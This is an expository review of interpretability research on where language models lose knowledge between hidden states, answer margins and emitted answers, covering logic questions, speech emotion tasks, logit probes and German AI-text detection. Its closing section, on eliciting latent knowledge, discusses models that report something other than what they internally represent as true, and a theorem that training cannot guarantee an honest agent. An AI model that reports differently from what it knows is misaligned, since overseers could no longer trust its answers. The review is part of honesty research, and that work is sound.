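A model can answer wrongly because it never computed the right answer or because it lost that answer on the way to the output. Villuri and colleagues separate these cases by scoring the same trials at three levels: a probe on the hidden state (the residual-stream vector at one layer), the margin between the two answer tokens, and the emitted answer. Information about the right answer can be lost, but not added, when the final hidden state is reduced to the margin and when the margin is reduced to a forced choice of YES or NO. The largest drop in AUROC therefore shows where the most information is lost.

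Here are the three levels for Qwen3-0.6B, the model that answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions.

| Level | AUROC | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at layer 18 | 0.964 | 0.950–0.976 | 89.8% |
| Output margin | 0.887 | 0.864–0.912 | 50.0% with the threshold at zero |
| Emitted answer | 0.500 | – | 50.0% |

The AUROC falls by about 0.08 between the probe and the margin and by 0.39 between the margin and the answer, so most of the loss happens at the last step, after the model has computed its logits.

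Villuri and colleagues scored the probe only on logical structures that it had not seen in training. The questions use 30 structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. A separate text encoder reached only 0.642 on the same questions.

However, the probe partly detects plausibility. A probe given only the candidate conclusions still reached 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included. Negating a sentence often makes it sound odd on its own. When the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one with the roles exchanged, the probe without premises fell to 0.592, and the probe with premises reached 0.915. So the model computes something about whether the conclusion follows, but 0.964 is too high an estimate of how well it does so.

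### How far the threshold is from the data

The mean margins of the valid and invalid conclusions are 1.72 standard deviations apart. For two bell curves of equal width, this d' gives

AUROC = Φ(1.72/√2) = Φ(1.22) = 0.888,

which agrees with the measured 0.887. It also predicts what a better threshold could achieve. A threshold midway between the two means would classify Φ(1.72/2), or 80.5%, of the questions correctly.

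The model's actual threshold is a margin of zero, far from the midpoint between the average margins for valid and invalid conclusions. The average margin overall is 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and the best threshold is 2.93. If the margins for each type of conclusion follow a bell curve, they average about 3.35 for valid conclusions and 2.52 for invalid ones. At those averages, the model gives YES a probability of about 97% and 93%, respectively. The entropy of the answer is low in both cases, at roughly 0.2 and 0.4 bits, so someone who looked only at entropy would think the model was confident in both.

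The criterion c is about −6.1 in units of the spread within each group, twice as far from zero as the −3.1 calculated from the corrected all-YES hit and false-alarm rates.

The same calculation fails for the 4-billion-parameter version. Its d' of 3.74 would imply an AUROC of 0.996 and a best accuracy of 97%, but the measured values are 0.979 and about 93%. The margins evidently don't follow two bell curves of equal width in this version, perhaps because a minority of hard questions lie far from the rest. Computing the AUROC directly from the scores is safer, and the formula can serve as a check.

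### One threshold or four worked examples

Villuri and colleagues corrected the small model's answers by fitting a single threshold to the margins from 29 structures and applying it to the thirtieth, repeating this for every structure. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%, about the maximum for a d' of 1.72. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and requires no labels, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions are valid.

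A common alternative estimates the model's bias toward particular answers by replacing the prompt's content with a meaningless placeholder. Here it reached only 55.9%, because the estimate moved by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the fitted threshold.

| 1,120 trials, Qwen3-0.6B | No examples | Four examples |
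|---|---|---|
| Average margin, in standard deviations above zero | 4.64 | 0.01 |
| Share of margins above zero | 100% | 52% |
| Margin AUROC | 0.880 | 0.893 |
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 81.9% |

The examples mainly recentred the margins, since the AUROC hardly changed. They also reordered the questions somewhat (the rank correlation between the two sets of margins was 0.79), but the new order was barely more accurate than the old one. The gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the examples taught the model to check a proof.

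Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, higher than any threshold on the original margins could achieve. The reasoning may have added new computation, or it may have brought out what the hidden state already contained, since the probe's accuracy was nearly as high, at 89.8%. Villuri and colleagues do not determine which.

The right threshold depends on the prompt. Across 90 combinations of five models, three phrasings, three pairs of answer words and two orders of the options, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Beyond about two standard deviations it was close to chance. Fitting a threshold to each combination reduced the 4B model's standard deviation across prompts from 10.7 percentage points to 2.2. A threshold carried over from another phrasing did less well, giving the small model 77–83%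 where the two phrasings had similar offsets and 63–75% where the offsets differed by two standard deviations. (With arbitrary letters as answers, some margins ranked the conclusions backwards, which no threshold can repair.)

The lean towards YES also appears before a model is trained to be an assistant. The base version of the 0.6B model already had an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero, with an AUROC of 0.91. The base 4B model's margins were centred close to zero.

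### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

When a model's answers are no better than chance, the probe and the margin together distinguish three conditions defined by Villuri and colleagues.

| Regime | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | A different threshold |
| Concealment | Near 0.5 | High | A different readout of the hidden state |
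| Absence | Low | Low | Nothing that a linear readout can extract |

A method that always found hidden knowledge would be useless for telling these apart, so Villuri and colleagues built a task on which it should sometimes find none. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up. The prompt then states a final position, and the model labels it correct or incorrect. Every incorrect position is the correct one for some other path of the same length, so the position alone doesn't reveal the answer. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

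Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time.

| Length of path | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 moves | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| 4–6 moves | 0.538 | 0.581 |

On the longer paths a linear probe finds almost nothing, as the test was meant to show.

The results on the shorter paths look closer to concealment than to a small version of the logic result, which is how Villuri and colleagues describe them. If the scores are normally distributed, the best threshold on the margin would give an accuracy of about 56%, while the probe could reach about 65%. On the short paths, the margin keeps 43% of the amount by which the probe's AUROC exceeds 0.5, compared with 83% on the logic questions. So even for one small model, where most of the information is lost depends on the task.

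### What changes at 4B and 8B

The larger Qwen3 models do far better on the logic questions, and little of what their probes detect is missing from the margin.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, forced choice with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
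| Probe AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe minus margin (95% interval) | 0.076 (0.057–0.096) | 0.010 (0.001–0.019) | 0.008 (0.000–0.019) |

The 8B model's free answers are worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 responses contain neither YES nor NO, a problem outside the three regimes. Forcing the model to choose one solves this and brings its score to 94.3% with the threshold at zero. Fitting the threshold therefore contributes nothing here, although Villuri and colleagues present the rise from 84.8% to 94.2% as a success for reading the margin with a fitted threshold.

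The small remaining gap is a net gain of 22 questions for the probe, or just under two percentage points. The probe correctly answered 52 of the 82 questions that the 4B model got wrong, but missed about 30 that the model got right.

It is uncertain how far these results generalise. The logic questions and mazes are synthetic and in English, the labels are exact, and the largest model has 8 billion parameters. On natural questions with noisy labels, the order of the levels and the sizes of the gaps could both differ.

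### Speech models lose more before the logits

In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) apply a similar comparison to a task where a threshold repairs much less. Five speech models listened to acted recordings from two collections and classified each speaker's emotion as happy, sad, angry or neutral. Peng and Nuchged compared four accuracies at the same answer token:

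- the answer the model emits
- the option with the highest logit
- a fitted linear rule that uses only the differences between the four option logits
- a fitted linear rule that uses the whole hidden state

With two options, the only difference is the margin, so the third level amounts to fitting a threshold. Four options give three differences, which the rule can reweight as well as shift.

The gaps between successive steps in the list sum exactly to the total gap between the emitted answer and the hidden state. The gap between the emitted answer and the highest logit was practically zero throughout. The decision-rule gap is between the highest logit and the fitted rule on the logits, and better use of the same logits could close it. The readout-coverage gap is between the fitted rule on the logits and the fitted rule on the hidden state.

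| Model and recordings | Emitted answer | Rule on option logits | Rule on hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3, CREMA-D | 90.6% | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio, CREMA-D | 70.3% | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, CREMA-D | 52.7% | 73.3% | 87.1% |
| Phi-4-MM, CREMA-D | 27.9% | 35.4% | 72.2% |
| Average of all ten conditions | 47.4% | 57.1% | 75.2% |

On average, 9.7 of the 27.8 missing points are lost in the decision rule, and the other 18.1 can't be recovered by a linear rule on the option logits. The split varies widely between models. Qwen2-Audio, like the logic model, loses most of its points in the decision rule. Phi-4-MM's accuracy is close to the chance rate of 25%, and no linear rule on its option logits would improve it much.

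The hidden-state rule has thousands of inputs and the logit rule has three, so the richer input alone could explain some of the coverage gap. Peng and Nuchged therefore looked for three directions in an intermediate layer that lie outside the space spanned by the four options' unembedding rows. They chose these directions using some speakers and tested them on others. For Phi-4-MM on CREMA-D, the outside directions gave an accuracy of 66.8%, compared with 34.2% for the three that separate the options. Only the outside directions were chosen using the emotion labels, so the comparison favors them. The result still shows that information outside the option readout carries over to new speakers.

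Part of the decision-rule gap can be closed without labels. Peng and Nuchged averaged the probability that a model gave each option over a batch of recordings, then lowered the logits of the options with higher averages. For example, if a model gives "neutral" an average probability of 0.4 and each other emotion 0.2, the correction lowers the logit of "neutral" by ln 2 (0.69) relative to the rest. This raised accuracy in all ten conditions, by 1.0 to 13.9 points, and closed 27% to 87% of the gap. The correction assumes that the four emotions are about equally common, which was nearly true of these recordings.

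The information beyond the logits, which a fitted threshold cannot recover, has little influence on the models' answers. Peng and Nuchged took pairs of recordings in which the same speaker said the same sentence with different emotions, and copied part of one recording's hidden state into the other's. Copying the part aligned with the option readout changed the answer 1.8 to 36.3 percentage points more often than copying a random part of the same dimension. Copying the emotion-related part outside that readout added at most 2.1 points.

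### Which logits count as the output?

A model gives a logit to every token in its vocabulary, but the comparisons above use only the logits of the permitted answers. Knowledge described as "lost before the logits" could therefore be missing from all the logits or only from those of the permitted answers. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) examine this difference in *What do your logits know?*, using three vision-language models. They showed each model an image and asked it to say in one word whether the image contained a particular object, such as a blue sphere. They then trained probes to predict other facts about the image from the hidden states and from various numbers of output logits.

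These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-generated scenes.

| What the probe receives | Accuracy on the object's colour | Accuracy on its shape |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Two logits, "Yes" and "No" | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Top 30–40 logits | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Best hidden state | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The two answer logits contain little information beyond what alters the answer, such as how much noise Fedzechkina and colleagues had added to the image. A few dozen logits are enough to recover most of the information about the object in the hidden state. One reason to expect this is that each logit is a known linear function of the normalized final vector. As many logits as the vector has dimensions would therefore determine it completely, provided their unembedding rows were linearly independent.

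Many commercial services reveal only the top 20 logits for each reply. Under that restriction, accuracy for colour was at most 0.48, which is still four times chance.

The study measures attributes of images, so it doesn't show that the verdict on a logic question can be recovered from the logits of unrelated words. But it weakens the argument that a poor margin means researchers need internal access. A researcher who has the full output distribution should train a probe on that too before describing knowledge as concealed.

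### Earlier claims of hidden knowledge

The best-known evidence that models encode knowledge missing from their answers comes from open-ended questions. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was right. The probes worked best at the token that completes the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table compares that probe's AUROCs with those of the best output-based score in their main comparison.

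| Questions | Mistral-7B: output | Mistral-7B: probe | Llama-3-8B: output | Llama-3-8B: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Winobias (pronouns) | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Math | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The comparison favours the probe because the probe was trained on labelled answers and the output scores were not. It is also a type-2 comparison, in which a probe can do well by recognising hard questions. When Orgad and colleagues tested probes on datasets they weren't trained on, the probes rarely beat the lowest logit among the answer's tokens. The information that transfers between tasks may therefore be mostly information the output already contains.

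Another of their experiments rules out question difficulty as the explanation. They sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. In some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer, using the probe raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, build a definition of knowledge on this kind of comparison. For each question they take every pair of one right and one wrong answer, and compute

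K = pairs in which the right answer has the higher score / all pairs.

A model has hidden knowledge if K is higher for a score computed from its hidden state than for any score computed from its output probabilities. An example question is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. Two right and four wrong candidate answers make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

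| Score from Gemma-2-9B | Pairs ranked correctly | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether the answer is correct | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Probe on the hidden state | 8 of 8 | 1 |

The full study used about 1,700 questions and up to 1,000 different sampled answers to each. The probe's average K was 40% higher than that of the best output score, but the gap varied widely between models and was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. These percentages are relative, so if the output score ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, a probe with a 40% higher K would rank 70% of them correctly.

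A misplaced threshold cannot explain this result, because K, like the AUROC, depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Villuri and colleagues found that most of the knowledge is already in the margin, but they studied a different task, on which the output happened to rank the answers well, so their finding doesn't refute Gekhman and colleagues.

The weak point is how Gekhman and colleagues estimated how much knowledge the output can reveal. Their definition calls for the best possible score computed from token probabilities, but they compared only three untrained scores with a probe trained on labelled answers. The choice of score mattered a lot, since asking the model to verify an answer gave a higher K than using its probability of generating that answer, for every model and type of question. A rule trained on the top few dozen logits from the verification question might narrow the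 gap with the probe further.

A known answer can be very hard to elicit. For about 7% of questions, none of 1,000 sampled answers was right, yet the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one once the researchers added it to the list. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the right answer had always been on the list.

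Another difficulty with freely written answers is that their wording may show that they are wrong. Villuri and colleagues also had models write the conclusions of the logic problems themselves. For the 4B model, ten visible features, such as length, format and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading, compared with 0.818 for the hidden-state probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are visibly wrong.

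The grading method also affected the comparison. With labels based on keyword matching, the probe and the visible features scored about the same, at 0.856 and 0.870. Careful grading cut the share of answers marked correct from 15.7% to 5.5%, and the visible features then scored well above the probe. The answers in the Gekhman study are short names, which can carry fewer such clues, but a classifier that sees only the answer text would still be a useful control.

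The large advantage of hidden states over the model's output can also shrink when the baseline improves. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, averaged the difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers to fifty labelled questions. Scoring candidate answers along that direction beat the models' log-probabilities by 38 to 52 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The log-probability baseline used no labelled examples. The paper is now listed as *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so the original claim should be given little weight.

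Other recent results are mixed. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness over prompt features by at most about three percentage points, which was within the variation between test folds. In one pooled evaluation in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two probes did worse than a simple length-based rule in all 20 runs. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio et al., 2025) only partly confirmed earlier findings about truth in hidden states, and found that those findings generalise poorly to text written by language models.

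By contrast, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) finds that hidden states contain information about correctness that log-probabilities do not. After 48 tokens of a response, the average and lowest log-probabilities predicted its correctness with an AUROC of 0.515, and adding hidden states raised this by 0.243. Across questions, hidden states did not beat every classifier that read the visible text, but a signal remained when comparing two answers to the same question.

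In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) describe cases where the hidden state seems to contain the right answer but the model chooses another. They identify one set of directions that predicts the right option and another that predicts the model's choice, and find that the two sets are less aligned where the gap between knowledge and answers is larger. Adjusting the hidden state so that the two sets give matching predictions improved accuracy. Comparing this adjustment with a correction fitted to the option logits would show how much of the improvement requires access to the hidden state.

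### When an AUROC meets a hit rate

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report a gap of 53 percentage points between a model's knowledge and its answers. They gave Qwen2.5-7B 400 patient cases, of which doctors had judged 144 hazardous and 256 benign. A probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model's written responses flagged only 65 of the hazardous cases, or 45.1%.

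The subtraction mixes an AUROC, which covers every threshold, with a hit rate, which belongs to one. A very cautious model could have all of the probe's sensitivity and still miss most hazards, provided it almost never raised a false alarm. To find out how rarely, convert the probe's AUROC into a d', assuming bell curves of equal width:

d' = √2 × z(0.982) = 2.97.

The hit rate gives z(0.451) = −0.12. With the same d', the false-alarm rate would have to satisfy

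z(FA) = −0.12 − 2.97 = −3.09,

which means a rate of 0.1%, or most likely no false alarms at all among 256 benign cases. The model actually flagged 40 of them, a rate of 15.6%.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's sensitivity with a very cautious threshold | 45.1% | 0.1% | 2.97 |
| The model's responses | 45.1% | 15.6% | 0.89 |
| Probe's sensitivity at the model's false-alarm rate | 97.5% | 15.6% | 2.97 |

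Caution therefore does not explain the missed hazards. At the same false-alarm rate, the probe would catch about 52 percentage points more of them, so the published gap of 53 points is close to the fair figure, but only by coincidence. Moving the threshold would not improve the model's accuracy either. It is already about 70%, the best possible with a d' of 0.89 and hazards in 36% of cases, compared with 96% for the probe.

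The all-YES model's graded margins had preserved most of the information, but here there are only written responses. Basu and colleagues classified these by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor". The search missed third-person advice, such as telling a coordinator to contact the patient's provider. A refined version found 105 of the 144 hazards (72.9%). If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 15.6%, d' would be 1.62, so a good part of the apparent loss may have occurred in the scoring and not in the model.

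Two facts also give reason to doubt that the probe measures knowledge of hazards. First, it already has an AUROC of 0.96 at the first layer, before the model has done much computation. Second, the cases come from two sources that look different. A doctor wrote 200 of them, including 132 of the hazards. The other 200 are real patient messages, and 188 of those are benign. A classifier that called every doctor-written case a hazard and every patient message benign would have an AUROC of 0.83 and be right 80% of the time, which is more often than the model.

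Pooling the doctor-written cases with the patient messages also inflates d' for the model's responses. It is 0.89 on the pooled data, but 0.38 on the doctor-written cases and 0.63 on the patient messages. The figure for patient messages is based on only 12 hazards.

Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the missed hazards by changing activations. Their most successful method added a direction that separates detected hazards from missed ones. It recovered 19 of the 79 missed hazards and lost 4 of the 65 detected ones, raising the hit rate to 55.6%. These counts leave out the benign cases, so the improvement could come from better use of the evidence or from a greater readiness to flag anything. Distinguishing the two would require the false-alarm rate after the change. Answering the same question about the original gap would require comparing, within each source, the probe's AUROC with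 that of a graded hazard score from the model's output.

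## Recognising a readout that points the wrong way

An AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a misplaced threshold cannot push it below 0.5. A readout that reliably ranks valid conclusions below invalid ones carries information about the two classes, but with the sign reversed. None of the three regimes of miscalibration, concealment and absence covers this case.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a pilot test that shows both kinds of failure. Four commercial models judged whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Under each of five prompts, every model labelled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90, so a different threshold would have caught many of the messages it missed. No threshold would have helped GPT-5.4-mini much, because its ratings had an AUROC between 0.20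 and 0.34.

A difference in scale between the classes can also reverse the ranking, even when the evidence is not reversed. Suppose that in the formula m = s × (e + b), the evidence e is 1 for valid conclusions and −1 for invalid ones, and the lean b is 3. If the scale s is 1 for valid conclusions and 3 for invalid ones, the margins are 4 and 6, so the invalid conclusions rank higher. Changing the lean to −3 reveals the problem, because the margins become −2 and −12 and the valid conclusions rank higher.

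### Six models judge German texts

Laubrock's main study used six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries, some by people and some by AI. The prompt asked for "Mensch" (human) or "KI" (AI). The score was the log-probability of "KI" minus that of "Mensch", averaged over both orders of the options, so a positive d' means AI texts scored higher.

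With identical prompts, probes two thirds of the way through the models separated the classes well, with a median d' of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did about as well or better, so the cues are ordinary differences in vocabulary and style. The models made little use of these cues in their answers.

| Model and texts | d', base | d', post-trained | AUROC, post-trained |
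|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, chats | −0.36 | −0.81 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B, summaries | +1.64 | +0.68 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B, newspaper | −0.36 | −1.01 | 0.24 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, summaries | +0.43 | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| OLMo 2 7B, chats | −0.07 | +0.28 | 0.58 |

With 61 human and 239 AI chats, uninformative scores would give an AUROC between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of samples (the range is a little wider in practice because many of the texts are related). Gemma's 0.28 is far outside that range. Someone who looked only at the one-word answers would have missed the reversal, because in 23 of 36 conditions the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, which looks like a misplaced threshold.

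Post-training lowered d' in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The average change over the six model families was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11). Adding two other prompt wordings gave an average of −0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease with all three wordings. The average decline is therefore fairly secure, but it is a poor guide to the change in any particular model and kind of text. Gemma's d' on the summaries fell but stayed positive, so not every decline is a reversal.

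On the chats, most of the post-trained models treated long words, adjectives, nouns and poor readability as signs of AI writing. In this collection, however, the students used more long words and adjectives than the AI writers, which had been told to sound like a private group chat. Laubrock suggests that the models judging the chats may have an outdated stereotype of AI prose, though the data do not allow a direct test of this.

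The valid cues also differ between kinds of text. When Laubrock applied Gemma probes trained on the newspaper segments to the chats, their median d' was about −0.5. Answers below chance may come from a rule that works on other texts, rather than from reading a single "authorship direction" with the wrong sign. Adding 16 labelled examples to the prompt reliably raised d' on the chats in 8 of 11 model conditions, but the post-trained Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 stayed slightly below zero.

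### Stating the base rate

If sensitivity (d') and criterion (c) describe these judgments properly, information about how common AI texts are should change c but not d'. Laubrock added a sentence to the prompt saying that either 20% or 80% of the texts were by AI.

| Change to the prompt | Average shift in c | Average change in d' |
|---|---|---|
| Stated share raised from 20% to 80% | 1.19 | 0.14 |
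| Order of the two options | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Presence of any base-rate sentence | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Both columns give the size of the change, regardless of direction. Raising the stated share moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards "KI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so c could not move. The changes in d' had no consistent direction, but the interval excluded zero in 28 comparisons, so they were not all noise. A difference in d' of 0.1 or 0.2 between two prompts is therefore weak evidence of a difference in knowledge.

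The same experiment tests the alternative explanation that a lean and an uneven scale together reverse the ranking. If that were correct, large shifts in the lean should strongly change d', but on average they did not.

It also shows how scale can mislead. For an ideal observer, raising the prior from 20% to 80% adds ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = 2.77 nats to the log-odds of every text. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40 nats and five of the six post-trained models by 3.67 to 10.93, which looks like a change from neglecting the prior to overreacting to it. But the post-trained models' log-odds also varied much more among texts of the same class. In standard deviations of that variation, the shift was 0.9 to 3.3 before post-training and 2.0 to 5.3 after it.

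### Negated statements, where post-training helped

Laubrock repeated the analysis with 748 pairs of true and false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The largest measurable d' with this many pairs is 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
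| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Post-training fixed the answers of the first four models. Before post-training, two of them (the Gemmas) had rarely put much probability on "True" or "False". The last two models' answers didn't need fixing, and post-training made OLMo 3's somewhat worse.

Laubrock trained a probe on simple statements without negation. On negated statements, its d' was −1.43 for Apertus and −1.28 for OLMo 2. The probe had evidently learned whether the city and the country belong together, without taking the "not" into account. The base models' answers may have gone wrong by following the same association, although Laubrock did not test this statement by statement.

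Reversing the sign of the readout would be a poor repair. For the Apertus base model, a d' of −0.88 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.27. Reversing the sign would raise this to 0.73, still far below the probe's AUROC, and would ruin the ranking of the simple statements, which is almost perfect without the reversal.

### Where the change sits

Laubrock compared checkpoints, the versions of a model saved at successive stages of training, to find when the changes from post-training arise. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example dialogues.

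Model stitching builds a hybrid from the lower layers of one checkpoint and the upper layers of another. The hybrid can work without adjustment because both checkpoints come from the same weights. Activation patching is more selective. It runs one checkpoint on a prompt, stores its residual stream after a given layer, and copies the stored vectors into the other checkpoint only at chosen positions. Here are both methods applied to Apertus and the textbook summaries.

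| Model | d' |
|---|---|
| Base | +0.43 |
| Fine-tuned | −0.04 |
| First 8 layers base, other 24 fine-tuned | +0.59 |
| First 8 layers fine-tuned, other 24 base | −0.50 |
| Fine-tuned, with base vectors at the text (layer 16) | −0.11 |
| Fine-tuned, with base vectors after the text (layer 16) | +0.41 |
| Base, with fine-tuned vectors at the text (layer 16) | +0.43 |
| Base, with fine-tuned vectors after the text (layer 16) | −0.42 |

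The first eight layers were enough to carry the difference into the other checkpoint, so fine-tuning changed more than the last steps before the output. By layer 16, halfway through the model, the difference was at the positions after the text, which contain the question and the answer cue. In earlier layers, the vectors at the text itself carried part of the difference in Apertus but none in OLMo 2.

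Several of these hybrids fall outside the range of the two original models, so stitching can identify weights that are sufficient to carry a difference, but not the computation that produces it. Patching has a similar limit, because the vectors at positions after the text already contain any information that reached them from the text in earlier layers.

For the negated statements, the repair depended mainly on layers 9 to 16. In OLMo 2, copying only the fine-tuned model's vectors for the statement's tokens into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had changed how the model encodes a negated sentence. In Apertus, the same kind of copying never transferred more than 23%. In all four models tested, from about the middle layer upwards, the improvement was carried by the vectors for tokens after the statement.

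### Two thousand labelled judgments

OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false, but Laubrock's search found none to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. To test whether such examples set the direction of the answers, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 judgments of German news texts. Only the added judgments differed between conditions. The table gives the d' of the answers.

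| Added judgments | New news texts | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Formal texts labelled AI | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| A question about topic instead | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

The model fine-tuned on correct labels gave excellent answers on news and good ones on the summaries, but it reversed its answers on the chats. Its activations still contained the information, since a probe trained on them separated the chats with a d' of 1.32.

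Laubrock predicted that these reversed answers would follow whatever distinguishes AI from human news. A probe fitted to news in the untouched base model ranked the chats much as the new answers did, with a rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels. A word-frequency classifier trained on the same news reached 0.32, so the answers follow something in the model's activations beyond vocabulary. The study does not explain the damage done by OLMo 2's official fine-tuning, because the condition with no added judgments did not reproduce it.

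### When the output lens shows nothing

A signal can also be missing from a lens altogether. In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight open omnimodal models, which process video, sound and text together. They wrote questions about 500 film clips and falsified one detail in half of them, for example by calling a maroon shirt blue. Besides four ordinary answers, the models could choose "the visual detail is incorrect" or "the audio detail is incorrect". Seven of the eight rejected at most 16.2% of the false visual details.

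Linear probes in seven models identified the questions with a false visual detail with 77% to 86% accuracy. A classifier that saw only the words of the question reached 73%. When Nguyen and colleagues removed from the activations what the text could predict, the probes still scored 77% to 81%. For sound, the probes scored only 65% to 70% after the same step. Two thirds of the questions in that comparison were ordinary, so always guessing "ordinary" would score 67%. The evidence for a separate audio signal is therefore very weak.

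In five of the models, the logit lens gave the correct option substantial probability at some layer for at least some questions. In the other three, OmniVinci, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Baichuan-Omni-1.5, that probability never rose above 0.04, although the probes reached 83% to 99% accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the signal in these three models lies in directions that the unembedding does not pick up, and add that a tuned lens might reveal more.

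That conclusion needs caution because the lens readings were just as low on ordinary questions, and the three models answered 54% to 75% of those correctly. At the last layer the logit lens reproduces the model's output, so a low reading there may mean that the models begin their answers with a token other than the option letter the lens was tracking. The lens also targeted the correct option, while the probe targeted the presence of a false detail. Baichuan's 99% comes from layer 2, so it probably reflects a superficial cue, and Nguyen and colleagues leave that model out of some of their averages.

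They also used the probe's signal to change the output, raising the logits of the two rejection options whenever a small trained network detected a false detail. Average balanced accuracy rose from 38% to 53%. When they limited the loss on ordinary questions to three points, the gain was 9.9 points. Without that limit, seven models did worse on ordinary questions, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as a shift of the decision boundary towards rejection. Raising the same two logits by a constant amount on every question would show how much of the gain depends on the probe.

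### Eliciting latent knowledge

All these probes learned their direction from labels. Labels are easy to get for authorship or geography, but may not exist for questions that people cannot answer reliably. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the general problem eliciting latent knowledge, meaning getting a model to report what it internally represents as true.

More labels of the same kind may not solve this problem. Suppose experts label the training questions. One readout could track what is true, and another could track what the experts would conclude. The two agree wherever the experts are right, so correct labels cannot distinguish them. They differ only on questions the experts would get wrong, which are the questions the readout is needed for.

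*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a formal version of this worry. If a training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it cannot guarantee an honest one, even if every evaluation during training is correct. The theorem covers questions about the values of variables, in a language that the developers and the agent share, and does not estimate how often training would fail. Probes have succeeded in practice. Mallen and Belrose recovered correct answers from the activations of "quirky" language models whose outputs were wrong, according to the review of earlier work in *Split Personality Training* (2026).

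### Contrast-consistent search

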